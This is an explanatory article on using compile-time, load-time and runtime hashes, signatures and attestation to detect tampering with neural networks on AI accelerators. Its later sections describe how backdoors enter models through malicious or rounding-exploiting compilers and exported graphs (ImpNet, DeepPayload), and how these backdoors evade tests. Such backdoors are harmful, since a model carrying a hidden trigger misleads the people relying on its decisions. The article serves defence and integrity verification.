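# Compile-time and runtime hashing for detecting tampering with neural networks on AI accelerators

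## What can be altered between training and output, and what a hash check needs

Compile-time hashing and runtime hashing are two ways to check whether a neural network has changed since its owner approved it. A neural network consists of weights, which are numbers it learned in training, and a description of the arithmetic that turns an input and those weights into an output. Before the network goes into service, a compiler usually translates it into code for an AI accelerator, which is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), that performs neural-network arithmetic. A hash function condenses data of any size into a short value called a digest, and almost any change to the data changes the digest. Compile-time hashing computes digests of the approved network when the compiler produces it. Runtime hashing repeatedly computes digests while the network is in service and compares them with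 the approved ones.

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on accelerators, cites work in which a little noise in the weights dramatically changed a network's predictions.

### From the weights file to the output

A toy example is a network that reads two sensors on a vehicle and chooses between "stop" and "go". Its weights are 5 and 2 for the stop score, and 3 and 4 for the go score. When the sensors read 3 and 1, the stop score is 5×3 + 2×1 = 17 and the go score is 3×3 + 4×1 = 13, so the vehicle stops.

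The network begins as a weights file, which holds 5, 2, 3, 4, and a computation graph, which lists the operations in order (multiply, add, pick the larger score). The supplier who trained the network can alter either file before releasing it, and anyone who handles the files afterwards can too. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), whose system *Sentry* authenticates models as a GPU loads them, consider attackers who intercept the files on their way to or from a public model hub, take over the hub, or can write to the user's own storage. They also include insiders, citing an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

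The compiler turns the graph into a device binary, the machine code for a particular accelerator. The binary contains kernels, programs that each perform one operation on the chip. Whoever controls the compiler can make it emit a kernel that adds 10 to the go score for certain readings, without changing the weights file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) therefore lists build systems and outside conversion services as untrusted. An attacker can also alter a model after it has been compiled. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes DeepPayload, an attack on mobile models that are already compiled and deployed. The attacker reverse-engineers the compiled model and inserts extra operations into its graph, which produce malicious behaviour when a chosen trigger appears and leave normal operation intact.

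Tampering can also happen on the host, the ordinary computer whose operating system and driver send work to the accelerator. On a GPU, the host's processor starts each task by calling a kernel. A host administrator, or an intruder with the same privileges, can therefore load a different binary, leave out a kernel or feed in different sensor readings. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker with full privileges on the host may reach the data the host sends without a sophisticated attack on the accelerator.

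The weights and the binary now sit in the accelerator's memory. The weights can be in DRAM outside the chip or in the small, fast memories on it, and *BARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for detecting flipped bits in weights, covers both. Somebody with physical access can flip bits with electromagnetic pulses or lasers, or tap the bus between memory and chip and rewrite the traffic. Another user of the same machine may be able to flip bits using only software, through Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses rows of memory to flip bits in a nearby row. Spoczynski and Melara name two more threats, malicious peripherals that write directly to GPU memory and programming errors such as buffer overflows. Lee and colleagues report that memory in the same package as the processor leaves no exposed bus to tap, and some threat models for GPUs treat such memory as trustworthy.

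The chip can compute the wrong output even when the weights and code are intact. Glitches in the clock or power supply disrupt the timing of its circuits, and researchers have induced such faults remotely on a reconfigurable chip shared by several users. A chip designer or manufacturer can also add a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that flips bits or rewires logic. If the trojan acts only rarely, normal testing after fabrication can miss it. Even a correct output must pass back through the host, where the administrator can change it, for example from "stop" to "go".

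### Digests, checksums, MACs and signatures

Most of the systems in this field use or build on the hash function SHA-256, which the US standards institute NIST specifies in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). The function pads the data, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes the blocks one after another into a running value. The final value, called the digest, is always 256 bits long, however many weights the input contains.

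The standard calls a hash function secure when two tasks are computationally infeasible: finding data that matches a given digest, and finding two different pieces of data with the same digest. Someone who wants to replace an approved model has to match a digest that already exists. A dishonest supplier could instead prepare two models with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and ship the other. Collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any such pair, prevents this. Matching pairs must exist because there are more possible files than digests, but finding one by brute force takes about 2^128 computations for an ideal 256-bit hash. For MD5, an older function, an attack finds a colliding pair within seconds on an ordinary computer. NIST plans to stop using SHA-1, another older function, in its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030 because of collision attacks.

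A checksum is a much cheaper kind of digest, meant for accidents. The simplest one adds up the data. Here is the toy network with its approved weights, with one weight changed, and with two weights changed in opposite directions:

| Weights | Sum | SHA-256 digest | Scores at readings 3 and 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3, 4 (approved) | 14 | the reference | stop 17, go 13 | stop |
| 4, 2, 3, 4 | 13 | differs | stop 14, go 13 | stop |
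| 4, 2, 4, 4 | 14 | differs | stop 14, go 16 | go |

The single change alters both the sum and the SHA-256 digest, although the vehicle still stops. The pair of changes sends the vehicle forward but leaves the sum at 14. Random faults seldom cancel out like this, so checksums detect them well, but an attacker who knows that the check is a sum can choose changes that cancel. The middle row also shows that a digest mismatch doesn't indicate how much a change matters, since harmless and disastrous changes both produce one.

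SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone who alters the weights can also compute a correct digest of the altered version. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by including a secret key in the computation, so nobody without the key can produce a valid code for new data. However, the same key both makes and checks the code, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. With a digital signature, the model's owner signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the digest and verify the signature, but cannot use that key to sign an altered model. Gan and Ghodsi use signatures this way to tie each model to an identified developer.

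Encrypting the weights does not remove the need for a hash check. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into small accelerators, uses an encryption mode in which flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the corresponding bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who can write to the memory can therefore corrupt weights in a controlled way, undetected, without being able to read them. *Tessera* calls this "a security-critical gap" and proposes a tree of hashes to close it.

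### The reference, the measurer and the comparer

A working check needs a reference digest of the approved version, a measurer that reads the deployed version and computes its digest, and a comparer that checks the two digests against each other and acts on a mismatch. An attacker who controls any of these can defeat the check. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for attestation, in which a device signs a statement about the firmware, code or data it has measured. It calls the approved digests "Reference Values", the measurer the "Attesting Environment" and the comparer the "Verifier".

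The reference digest is the easiest part to get wrong. If the toy network's digest is stored in the same folder as the weights, an intruder who can write to that folder can replace both, and the check will still pass. Signing the digest fixes this as long as the intruder can't also replace the public key used to verify the signature. A signature doesn't help if a supplier altered the weights before the owner computed the reference, because the altered weights will match it at every later check.

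The measurer is harder to protect on an accelerator, because the host is the obvious component to do the measuring. If the driver computes the digests, an intruder who has taken over the driver can make it hash a saved copy of 5, 2, 3, 4 and report the result while the accelerator runs on 4, 2, 4, 4. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require isolation between the measurer and whatever it measures. This can range from the separation between two processes under one operating system to special hardware that resists glitches and physical probing. They also warn that some components look like measurers but aren't. A Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, collects no measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, and the two together form the measurer.

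One measuring component can check the next. In an example from the same document, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, and that program then measures the operating-system kernel. No other component measures the first one, which is called the root of trust, and the evidence for its integrity is typically the manufacturer's word. If the manufacturer is the attacker and the trojan is in the root of trust, a matching digest provides no evidence against tampering.

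Running the comparer on a separate machine keeps an intruder on the host from patching it to report a match every time. The intruder can still record a good response and resend it later. The usual remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the comparer sends with each request and the device signs along with its measurements. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may be signing measurements it collected long before.

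Published designs make different assumptions about what an attacker can control. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the parties who sign and verify are secure, so their threat model excludes a hostile host administrator. Spoczynski and Melara treat the host's operating system as hostile, but their protection against it relies on Intel TDX Connect, which extends a processor's protected area to accelerators. Their paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as capabilities that await this technology. By 2025 they had built fast hashing on the GPU, but the defence against a hostile host was still only planned.

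### When the comparison happens

A compile-time hash can reveal tampering only if a measurer later reads and hashes the weights again and a comparer checks the new digest against the original. For example, if the owner records the digest of the weights 5, 2, 3, 4 on Monday and somebody changes them to 4, 2, 4, 4 on Tuesday, the recorded digest stays the same and is still correct for Monday's weights.

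The checks are named for when they make that comparison. A compile-time check compares the compiler's input files with digests from their supplier, and compile time is also the natural time to record reference digests of the output. A load-time check makes the comparison once, as the host places the model on the accelerator. Runtime hashing then repeats it while the model answers requests. Each check needs a reference digest for the exact bytes it will read. If the compiler rounds the weights to a smaller number format, the digest of the original file won't match anything in the accelerator's memory, so the owner needs another digest for the compiled form.

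The time-of-check gap is the interval between any check and the use that relies on it. In a classic case from MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but in between an attacker makes the name point to a different file. A model loader that hashes a weights file and then opens it again to load it has the same flaw. The gap can be long with accelerators. According to Spoczynski and Melara, hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the host's processor can take several minutes, the data must then move to the GPU, and an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory can alter it after the check.

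The paper proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself and claims that this eliminates the gap between the check and the use. That seems too strong. The weights no longer have to be moved between the two, which is a real gain, but they remain in writable memory afterward, and the paper's own threat model includes attackers who write to GPU memory after the first verification. According to MITRE, shortening the interval "will not fix the problem", though it may make an attack harder. A lock that takes effect before the check and holds through the use does close the gap. Without such a lock, runtime hashing only narrows it, because an attacker who alters the weights just after one comparison and restores them before the next will pass both.

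### Four claims that a matching digest may or may not support

People say that a model "passed its integrity check" and can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim is that the file is unaltered. Comparing a digest of the file on disk with a trustworthy reference can support this claim for the moment when the measurer read the file. The comparison does not show whether the copy on the accelerator is unaltered.

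To show that the accelerator's memory is unaltered, the measurer has to read it, and the result covers only the bytes read. Weights can exist in several places at once, so a digest of the DRAM won't reveal a flipped bit in a copy already on the chip. A digest of the weights also doesn't cover the device binary.

The claim that the declared computation ran is stronger still. All four toy weights and the whole binary can match their references even if the host skips a kernel, a power glitch corrupts an addition, or the administrator changes the answer before it is returned. Hashes of stored data cannot rule out these failures, so supporting this claim requires evidence about the execution itself.

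A hash check cannot establish that a model is safe. A digest match means that two pieces of data are the same, so if the approved model contained a backdoor, a faithful copy does too. Tests done before approval may not have revealed it. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) demonstrates models that behave cleanly in tests before compilation and acquire a working backdoor when an ordinary compiler processes them. If an owner tested such a model, compiled it and then took reference digests of the compiled model, every later check would succeed despite the backdoor.

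## Hashing the model and its compiled code at compile time

Checking more often afterwards won't help if the compile-time digests are incomplete or the build was already malicious. Computing a digest takes one command, so most of the work in compile-time hashing goes into controlling the build.

### From the source model to a signed list

The owner first records everything that can affect the compiler's output: the weights file, the computation graph, the compiler's exact version and settings, any prebuilt kernel libraries, and the type of chip. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, advises users to check a model's signature each time they use it, including as an input to another model. Under this advice, the owner should verify the supplier's signature just before compiling. The owner then compiles the model and hashes the results.

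Compilers can merge weights as well as round them, which is another reason to hash the weights both before and after compilation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* includes a tiny network that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0. TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, merges the steps into 0.1x + 0.2, so the 0.3 in the source file is missing from the compiled version.

Hashing each part separately also helps the owner work out where a change happened:

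| Digest of | Tampering it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | an edited or swapped weights file before compilation | everything the compiler does |
| Computation graph | an added branch or a missing layer in the graph file | kernels that don't do what the graph describes |
| Compiled weights | changes made after compilation | whether they follow from the source weights |
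| Device binary | patched or replaced kernels | kernels that other software generates later |
| Build record (compiler version, settings, libraries) | a different build released under the same name | malicious code inside the listed compiler |

If somebody changes the toy network's compiled weights from 5, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 2, 4, 4 a week after the build, only the compiled-weights digest stops matching. The owner can therefore start by investigating storage and deployment rather than the supplier.

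The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends collecting the digests in a manifest and signing that. If the owner signed each file separately, an attacker could pair last year's graph with this year's weights, and both signatures would still verify. Before signing, the tool puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and format, because the same digests in a different order would produce a different signature. It can also hash the whole manifest into a single root digest, so other documents can refer to the model by one value. A verifier accepts the model only if the signature is valid and every file on disk matches its entry.

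Hashing files individually lets several processors share the work and lets users check just the files they need. The Coalition suggests hashing very large files in portions. *Methods to protect neural network models* (2023), US patent 11,568,062, describes using one such scheme in self-driving cars. Before deployment, software cuts the model into segments that match the size of a secure memory area on the car's computer. It hashes each segment, signs the list of hashes and stores the list in the executable file. The computer can later load and check one segment at a time. An owner who hashed the model only as a whole couldn't do this, so decisions at compile time limit which runtime checks are possible.

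The Coalition wants producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

### Tying the digests to an identity

If the private key behind a signature leaks, a thief can use it to sign malicious models. The Coalition describes SolarWinds, an attack on a software supplier, as this kind of key misuse.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a protocol many websites use for sign-in. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the signature to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where a company can look for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. The log doesn't prevent such signatures,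 and someone has to check it to find them.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the file format that carries these signatures. A signature file contains a list of every model file with its digest, and a signature over that list. This file is separate from the model, which stays unchanged. The format supports Sigstore, company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, which offer different levels of assurance. A bare key links the model only to whoever holds the key, so the verifier has to find out who that is another way.

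The accompanying tool is usable but still new. Maruseac called version 1.0 "the first stable release", but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the October 2025 version, still lists the software as alpha. According to *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), a quarterly report from an OpenSSF working group, the 1.1 releases added support for private Sigstore installations and a second hash function, BLAKE3, and IBM and Cohere adopted model signing. Sigstore has also redesigned its transparency log to make it cheaper to run.

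The largest deployment these projects describe is at NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects the model on its way to the customer but not during the earlier period that concerns the Coalition. OpenSSF has tested something similar with Kaggle, Google's model hub, where a prototype signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for authors, but a model altered before upload also gets a valid signature.

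Signing does not protect against a malicious distributor altering a model if the distributor can also replace the verification key, although the Coalition claims that signing "completely eliminates" this risk. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the model, its signature and the certificate from the same catalogue service. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice if it were replaced.

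A valid signature may also support a narrower claim than the user assumes. The Coalition distinguishes the claim that a model has a certain digest (integrity) from the claim that somebody made it by a certain process from certain inputs (provenance). Checking that a binary was compiled from particular weights requires a provenance claim. The OpenSSF tool covers integrity, and signed provenance is planned for later releases. The working group has also started a separate project on end-to-end provenance. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif adds that Sigstore signs stored model files and doesn't cover inference outputs.

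Signing adds work to every release, though it doesn't slow the model's answers. The Coalition asks for a new signature whenever a producer retrains, fine-tunes or quantizes a model (rounds its weights to a smaller number format). Each type of chip also needs its own binary. An owner who supports three types of chip and updates the weights monthly has 36 builds a year to hash and sign, not counting those for compiler updates.

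### Rebuilding the binary to check the builder

An outsider can test a provenance claim by repeating the build if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and instructions gets identical bytes. For example, the owner can publish a digest of the device binary, and two unrelated laboratories can compile the model themselves. If all three digests match, an intruder on the owner's build machine didn't alter the binary, unless the same intruder also compromised both laboratories.

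A mismatch is harder to interpret, because most mismatches have innocent causes. Many build tools write the current time into their output, so two builds made a minute apart have different digests even when every instruction is the same. Folder names and the order in which a tool reads files can also change the digest. Builders can remove these differences by setting a fixed date and a standard folder layout. A new compiler version may arrange the same arithmetic differently, so the build record should identify the compiler by the digest of its program file rather than by a label such as "latest", which refers to different software over time.

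Autotuning causes a mismatch that is harder to eliminate. An autotuning compiler produces several versions of a kernel, times each on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. If one version of a matrix multiplication takes 1.00 milliseconds and another takes 1.01, a slightly warmer chip can reverse their order, so two honest builders can end up with different binaries.

Turning autotuning off restores the match but makes the compiled code slower. A better remedy is to tune once, save the choices in a file, and treat that file as another input with its own digest. The laboratories then compile with the saved choices instead of timing kernels themselves. This lets them confirm that the recorded inputs produce the binary, which is what matters for detecting tampering, though not that the owner picked the fastest kernels.

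### Backdoors that compilation creates

The main weakness of compile-time hashing is that if the compilation itself is malicious, the hash will match the malicious output. Getting matching digests from three builders gives little evidence of safety if all three downloaded the same infected compiler.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem for neural networks by modifying TVM to add a hidden test for a secret pattern in the input. When the pattern appeared, the compiled model gave an answer the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. It didn't change the weights or the training data, so digests of the source files would all have matched.

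Testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. The image pattern had 300 bits of entropy, so a defender who knew the general style of trigger would still face about 2^300 possibilities. The text pattern had only 22 bits, but it never occurred in a copy of Wikipedia. The backdoor is also hard to find by reading the binary. In a compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, within a program of several tens of thousands of lines. Clifford and colleagues judged detection from the compiled code intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knew the precise attack.

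They also considered running each input twice, adding a little random noise the second time to destroy the pattern. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a pattern that survives the noise. They advised users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

Reproducible builds help if the infection exists only in one distributor's copy of the compiler, because a laboratory that built its compiler from clean source will get a different digest. They don't help if the attacker added the malicious code to the compiler's public source, because every laboratory will then reproduce the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues think only line-by-line review would catch that, and they note that developers rarely do it.

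The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed cases of related attacks outside the laboratory, in which models on public hubs contained hidden branches added during export to a standard file format. Export comes before compilation, so in these cases an owner could compare the exported graph with the original. If the owner hashed the exported graph without comparing them, later hash checks would accept the hidden branch as part of the model.

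*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* describes an attack that needs no malicious compiler and depends on rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of an addition can change the last digits. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster. The paper tested three unmodified compilers on a CPU and a GPU and found small differences in the outputs every time, but no model's decision changed on 100 random inputs.

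The attacker here is the model's supplier, who prepares the network so that a trigger in the input amplifies a tiny rounding difference until it changes the decision. On six models, the trigger had no meaningful effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and the compiled models still agreed with the originals on all clean inputs. The attack also worked on compilers other than the one the attacker had prepared for.

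The paper also reports "natural triggers", input patterns for which compilation alone changes the model's decision, in 31 of the 100 models it covers from among the most downloaded on the Hugging Face hub. This is weaker evidence of danger because the search began with inputs on which the model's top two scores were almost tied. It shows that compilation can change a close decision, not that anybody planted a backdoor in those models.

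Rebuilding does not protect against the deliberate version, since honest laboratories with clean compilers will all produce the same backdoored binary. Owners should at least run their acceptance tests on the compiled model and hash those exact bytes, instead of testing the source model and hashing the binary. These tests can still miss a backdoor because ordinary accuracy tests won't contain the trigger. Some backdoor detectors also need gradients (how the output responds to small changes inside the network), which compiled models usually lack the functions to compute.

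### Kernels that don't exist at compile time

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner has a complete binary to hash. On GPUs, the owner often doesn't, because just-in-time compilation generates machine code after the program has started.

NVIDIA's compiler can include a kernel in a program both as machine code for a particular generation of GPU and as PTX, an intermediate code that works across generations. If the program contains no machine code compatible with the GPU, the driver translates the PTX when the program loads and usually caches the result on the host. The owner's digest covers the PTX, but the machine code that runs also depends on the driver, so a driver update can change it without changing the shipped file.

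PyTorch, a popular neural network framework, postpones even more of the work. Its torch.compile function traces the model's operations and generates kernels for them only when the model first runs. On GPUs, it commonly writes these kernels in Triton, a language with its own just-in-time compiler and optional autotuning. An input of a new shape, such as an unusually large batch of requests, can cause torch.compile to generate another kernel long after the owner has signed the manifest.

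The most direct remedy is ahead-of-time compilation. The owner compiles every kernel for a known chip, ships only machine code and turns off the driver's translation, so the digest can cover all the model's kernels. PyTorch has a tool for packaging models this way, and Graphcore's compiler likewise produces the binary for its chips before the job starts. The owner has to know the chips and the range of input shapes in advance, and the model will fail on a machine with an unexpected GPU. Compiling ahead of time can also make the model harder to inspect. TVM can either compile a whole model into one library or leave the graph as a readable file that calls compiled functions. Clifford and colleagues chose the single library for their attack because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct.

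An owner who needs torch.compile can use a signed cache. A trusted machine runs the model on representative inputs, the owner signs the kernels this generates, and the serving machines accept only those kernels. A serving machine must not generate a new kernel when the cache lacks one, because it would then run code that nobody has hashed.

Ordinary caches don't provide this protection. Many use hashes, but they typically hash the source code and settings to find the right entry. This doesn't check the machine code stored there, so somebody who can write to the cache folder can put a malicious kernel under the correct name. US patent application 2021/0383026, *Integrity Verification of Pre-Compiled Artificial Intelligence Model Blobs Using Model Signatures* (2021), has a similar weakness. It describes a system that computes an identifier from the source model and writes it into the compiled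 file. Before reusing the file, the system recomputes the identifier from the source and checks that it matches. The identifier doesn't depend on the compiled code, so an attacker who copied it into a malicious file would apparently pass. One variant uses only the first and last weights of each channel in large layers, so changes to the weights in between would go unnoticed.

If the input shapes vary too much for any cache to cover, the owner can hash the compiler, driver, kernel source, settings and saved tuning choices that together generate the kernels. These digests can be computed before deployment and cover kernels generated later. However, they only identify the tools that should have produced a kernel, and an intruder could still replace the kernel afterwards. A trusted component therefore has to hash each kernel as it is generated, and a separate machine can regenerate a sample of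 the kernels and compare them. The comparison works only if the same input always generates the same kernel, so all the problems of reproducible builds recur while the model is in service.

Ahead-of-time compilation seems best for a fleet of identical chips that serves one model. Signed caches suit services with predictable inputs. Hashing the generator and its output is the most flexible option but the hardest to implement correctly.

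### Hashing inspected code for arms control

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that countries use the same technique to check each other's weapons under treaties that limit what AI may control. An inspector might examine a military drone to confirm that a human decides whether to fire. The owner could change the software within minutes of the inspection, so it provides little evidence of how the drone will work the following week.

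Under the proposal, the inspector keeps a digest of the approved code and compares it with a new one at the next visit. The digest doesn't disclose the code, which makes inspection easier for a military to accept. To limit the intrusion further, Mittelsteadt would open only the important subsystems, such as weapons release, to inspection. He also suggests a "hashing device" inside the drone that would occasionally hash the code and broadcast the result, though he presents it as theoretical.

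The main difficulty he discusses is that somebody might break the hash function and write prohibited code with the same digest as approved code. He considers this extremely unlikely, and points out that anyone who broke Bitcoin's hash function could make a lot of money.

Other problems look more serious. Inspectors can read source code, but the drone runs a binary, and ImpNet shows how far the two can differ. So they would need to compile the inspected source themselves, with a compiler both countries trust, and hash the result. Software updates are also a problem because a routine bug fix changes the digest, just as a violation does. Each update would need a new inspection, or at least a new comparison of the source.

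The measurer problem is harder for the hashing device under a treaty than in a company, where the owner wants the check to work and the intruder is someone else. Under a treaty, the party with a motive to cheat owns the drone, its memory and the wiring around the device, so it could feed the device a saved copy of the approved code.

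## Checking the hash when the model is loaded onto the chip

A signed reference digest identifies the build that the model's owner approved. An owner who rents an accelerator in somebody else's data centre also needs evidence that this build reached the chip. A compromised host can't supply that evidence, so load-time systems rely on a small security processor in or beside the accelerator.

### From power-on to the release of a key

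Suppose the owner encrypts the toy network's weights and device binary, sends them to the data centre and keeps the key.

When the accelerator starts, code in read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the piece after it in the same way, a process called secure boot. Each piece also measures the next one, which means hashing it and storing the digest where later software can't change it. The owner needs the signature to confirm who made the firmware and the digest to identify its version, because a two-year-old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature.

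The owner then sends a nonce. The security processor signs it together with the stored digests, using a private key that never leaves the device. The owner follows a chain of certificates from this key back to the manufacturer, confirms the nonce and compares the digests with reference values. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the model's decryption key so that only this device can recover it. The device decrypts the model and, in a complete design, hashes it and compares the result with the compile-time reference before running the model.

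Withholding the key unless the hashes match stops an intruder from ignoring a mismatch and starting the model anyway. The intruder could still answer requests with a different network, so the people who send requests should also check the signed report and encrypt their inputs for the device it describes.

### Graphcore's ITX

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that follows these steps nearly to the end. Its IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) are experimental additions to Graphcore's IPU that take up less than 1% of the chip. The root of trust is the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a separate microcontroller on the same board.

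A job begins on a trusted machine away from the data centre, where the compiler produces the device binary and a job manifest. The manifest lists the binary's digest, the points at which the chip will exchange data with the host, and which encryption key applies to each data stream. The model's developer encrypts the binary and the initial weights and uploads them. Other parties can contribute encrypted training data.

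The first time the CCU starts, it generates a random secret that the manufacturer never sees. At every later start, it derives its signing keys from this secret and from digests of its own firmware. Modified firmware therefore gets different keys and normally can't sign reports as if it were the approved version. Vaswani and colleagues describe one exception, in which a malicious second-stage bootloader uses the card's permanent identity key to certify a false firmware digest. They designed a fix but left it out of the prototype, which relies on secure boot to keep such a bootloader from running.

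When the host requests a job, the CCU switches the IPU into a mode that blocks the host from accessing the IPU's memory and settings, then wipes the memory. The CCU's signed report contains digests of the settings, a small loading program and the job manifest. It also contains a public key that the CCU has just created for this run, which serves as a nonce. Each party encrypts its secrets with that key, so if the host replays an old report, the current run can't decrypt the secrets.

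The parties check the manifest before releasing anything. If they don't trust one another, each can review the source and compile it to confirm that it yields the same manifest and binary. This is another use of the reproducible build, with the data providers doing the checking instead of independent laboratories.

The loading program then runs on each of the IPU's 1,472 cores and fetches that core's part of the binary in blocks of up to 1 kilobyte. Circuits between the host and the cores decrypt each block and check its message authentication code (MAC). The loading program also compares each block's number with the one it expects, so the host can't repeat or reorder blocks. Finally, the cores hash the decrypted binary, and the CCU compares the combined digest with the one in the manifest.

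The prototype doesn't perform this final comparison, which would confirm that the code in the chip's memory matches the compile-time reference. The tags still prevent a host without the key from altering the code, but anyone with the key can produce valid tags for any program. A dishonest model developer could therefore show the data providers a manifest for one binary and load another.

Vaswani and colleagues report a performance overhead of less than 5%, but only the largest of their three workloads met that figure. They trained the image classifiers ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small images. ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, an overhead of 3%, compared with about 14% for ResNet-56 and 58% for ResNet-20. Nearly all of the overhead came from setting up and closing down the protected mode, which added about half a minute to each job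 regardless of its length. Encryption while the job ran accounted for only 4% of the total. Half a minute is negligible in a training run that lasts weeks, but it would matter for a service that often restarts models.

The tests used one IPU on a development board that ran below full speed. In the design for larger jobs, the links between IPUs carry unencrypted data. An attacker with physical access could change intermediate results as they pass between chips, and the binary's digest would still match. The wiring between the CCU and the IPU is also exposed, so the same attacker could steal keys. The paper proposes moving the CCU onto the chip and encrypting the links in a later generation.

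### Why a binary's digest covers more on an IPU than on a GPU

On a GPU, the host launches each kernel and passes it the memory addresses of its data. An attacker who has compromised the driver can therefore skip the toy network's addition, or make its multiplication use different weights, without changing any kernel's digest.

The IPU's compiler sets in advance which core performs each operation, when it runs and where the result goes. It can do this because each core works from its own on-chip memory, which has a fixed access time, so the compiler can calculate how long every instruction will take. The cores alternate between computing and exchanging data, and they can run many rounds without the host. The order "multiply, add, pick" is therefore part of the binary, and removing a step changes the digest.

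The host still delivers data when the cores request it. It can withhold a block, which stops the job, or send the wrong one, which fails authentication. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with GuardNN, an earlier accelerator design that encrypts the data but leaves the instruction schedule to the host. They argue that GuardNN doesn't guarantee integrity, because an attacker who controls the host can alter the schedule.

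The binary's digest covers how data moves through the program but not the values of the weights. In ITX the initial weights arrive as a separate encrypted stream, so changing them does not change the binary's digest. Authentication tags protect the stream from tampering by the host. To ensure that the chip loads particular weights, an owner would also have to put the weights' digest in the manifest and have the chip check it.

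### What NVIDIA's signed report covers

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide such virtual machines. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and keeps control of execution, so the owner has to trust far more software than with ITX.

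NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) from patents, the open parts of the driver and traffic intercepted on an H100. They found a chain of security processors on the GPU that start one another. The driver supplies some of their firmware, which the GPU runs only after verifying NVIDIA's signature.

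To attest itself, the GPU signs a report of 64 records, each containing the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It derives the signing key from a secret in its fuses and from its firmware's digests. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the certificates, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate so that a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It then downloads two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU card) and one for the "driver", and compares their digests with those in the report. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

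The name of the second manifest is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the main processor.

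NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that an attestation result can contain, and none of them covers the user's kernels or the model's weights. The statements include whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was enabled, and whether the measurements matched the two manifests. NVIDIA supplies all the reference digests for this comparison, so the owner's compile-time digests are not used.

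| Component | In the GPU's signed report? | Where the owner has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, fuses and firmware the driver loads | yes | the GPU's report |
| Driver | no | the main processor's attestation |
| Operating system, CUDA libraries and serving software | no | the main processor's attestation |
| The model's kernels and weights | no | a separate hash check by attested software |

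The main processor's attestation therefore has to cover everything in the virtual machine that can influence the GPU. Its signed report contains a digest of the software present at launch, but the virtual machine may read other files from disk later. The user in the forum thread suggests two Linux features for the driver. IMA hashes files before the system uses them, and dm-verity checks each disk block against a tree of hashes as the system reads it. If the owner includes the tree's top hash in the launch image, the processor's report indirectly covers the whole disk.

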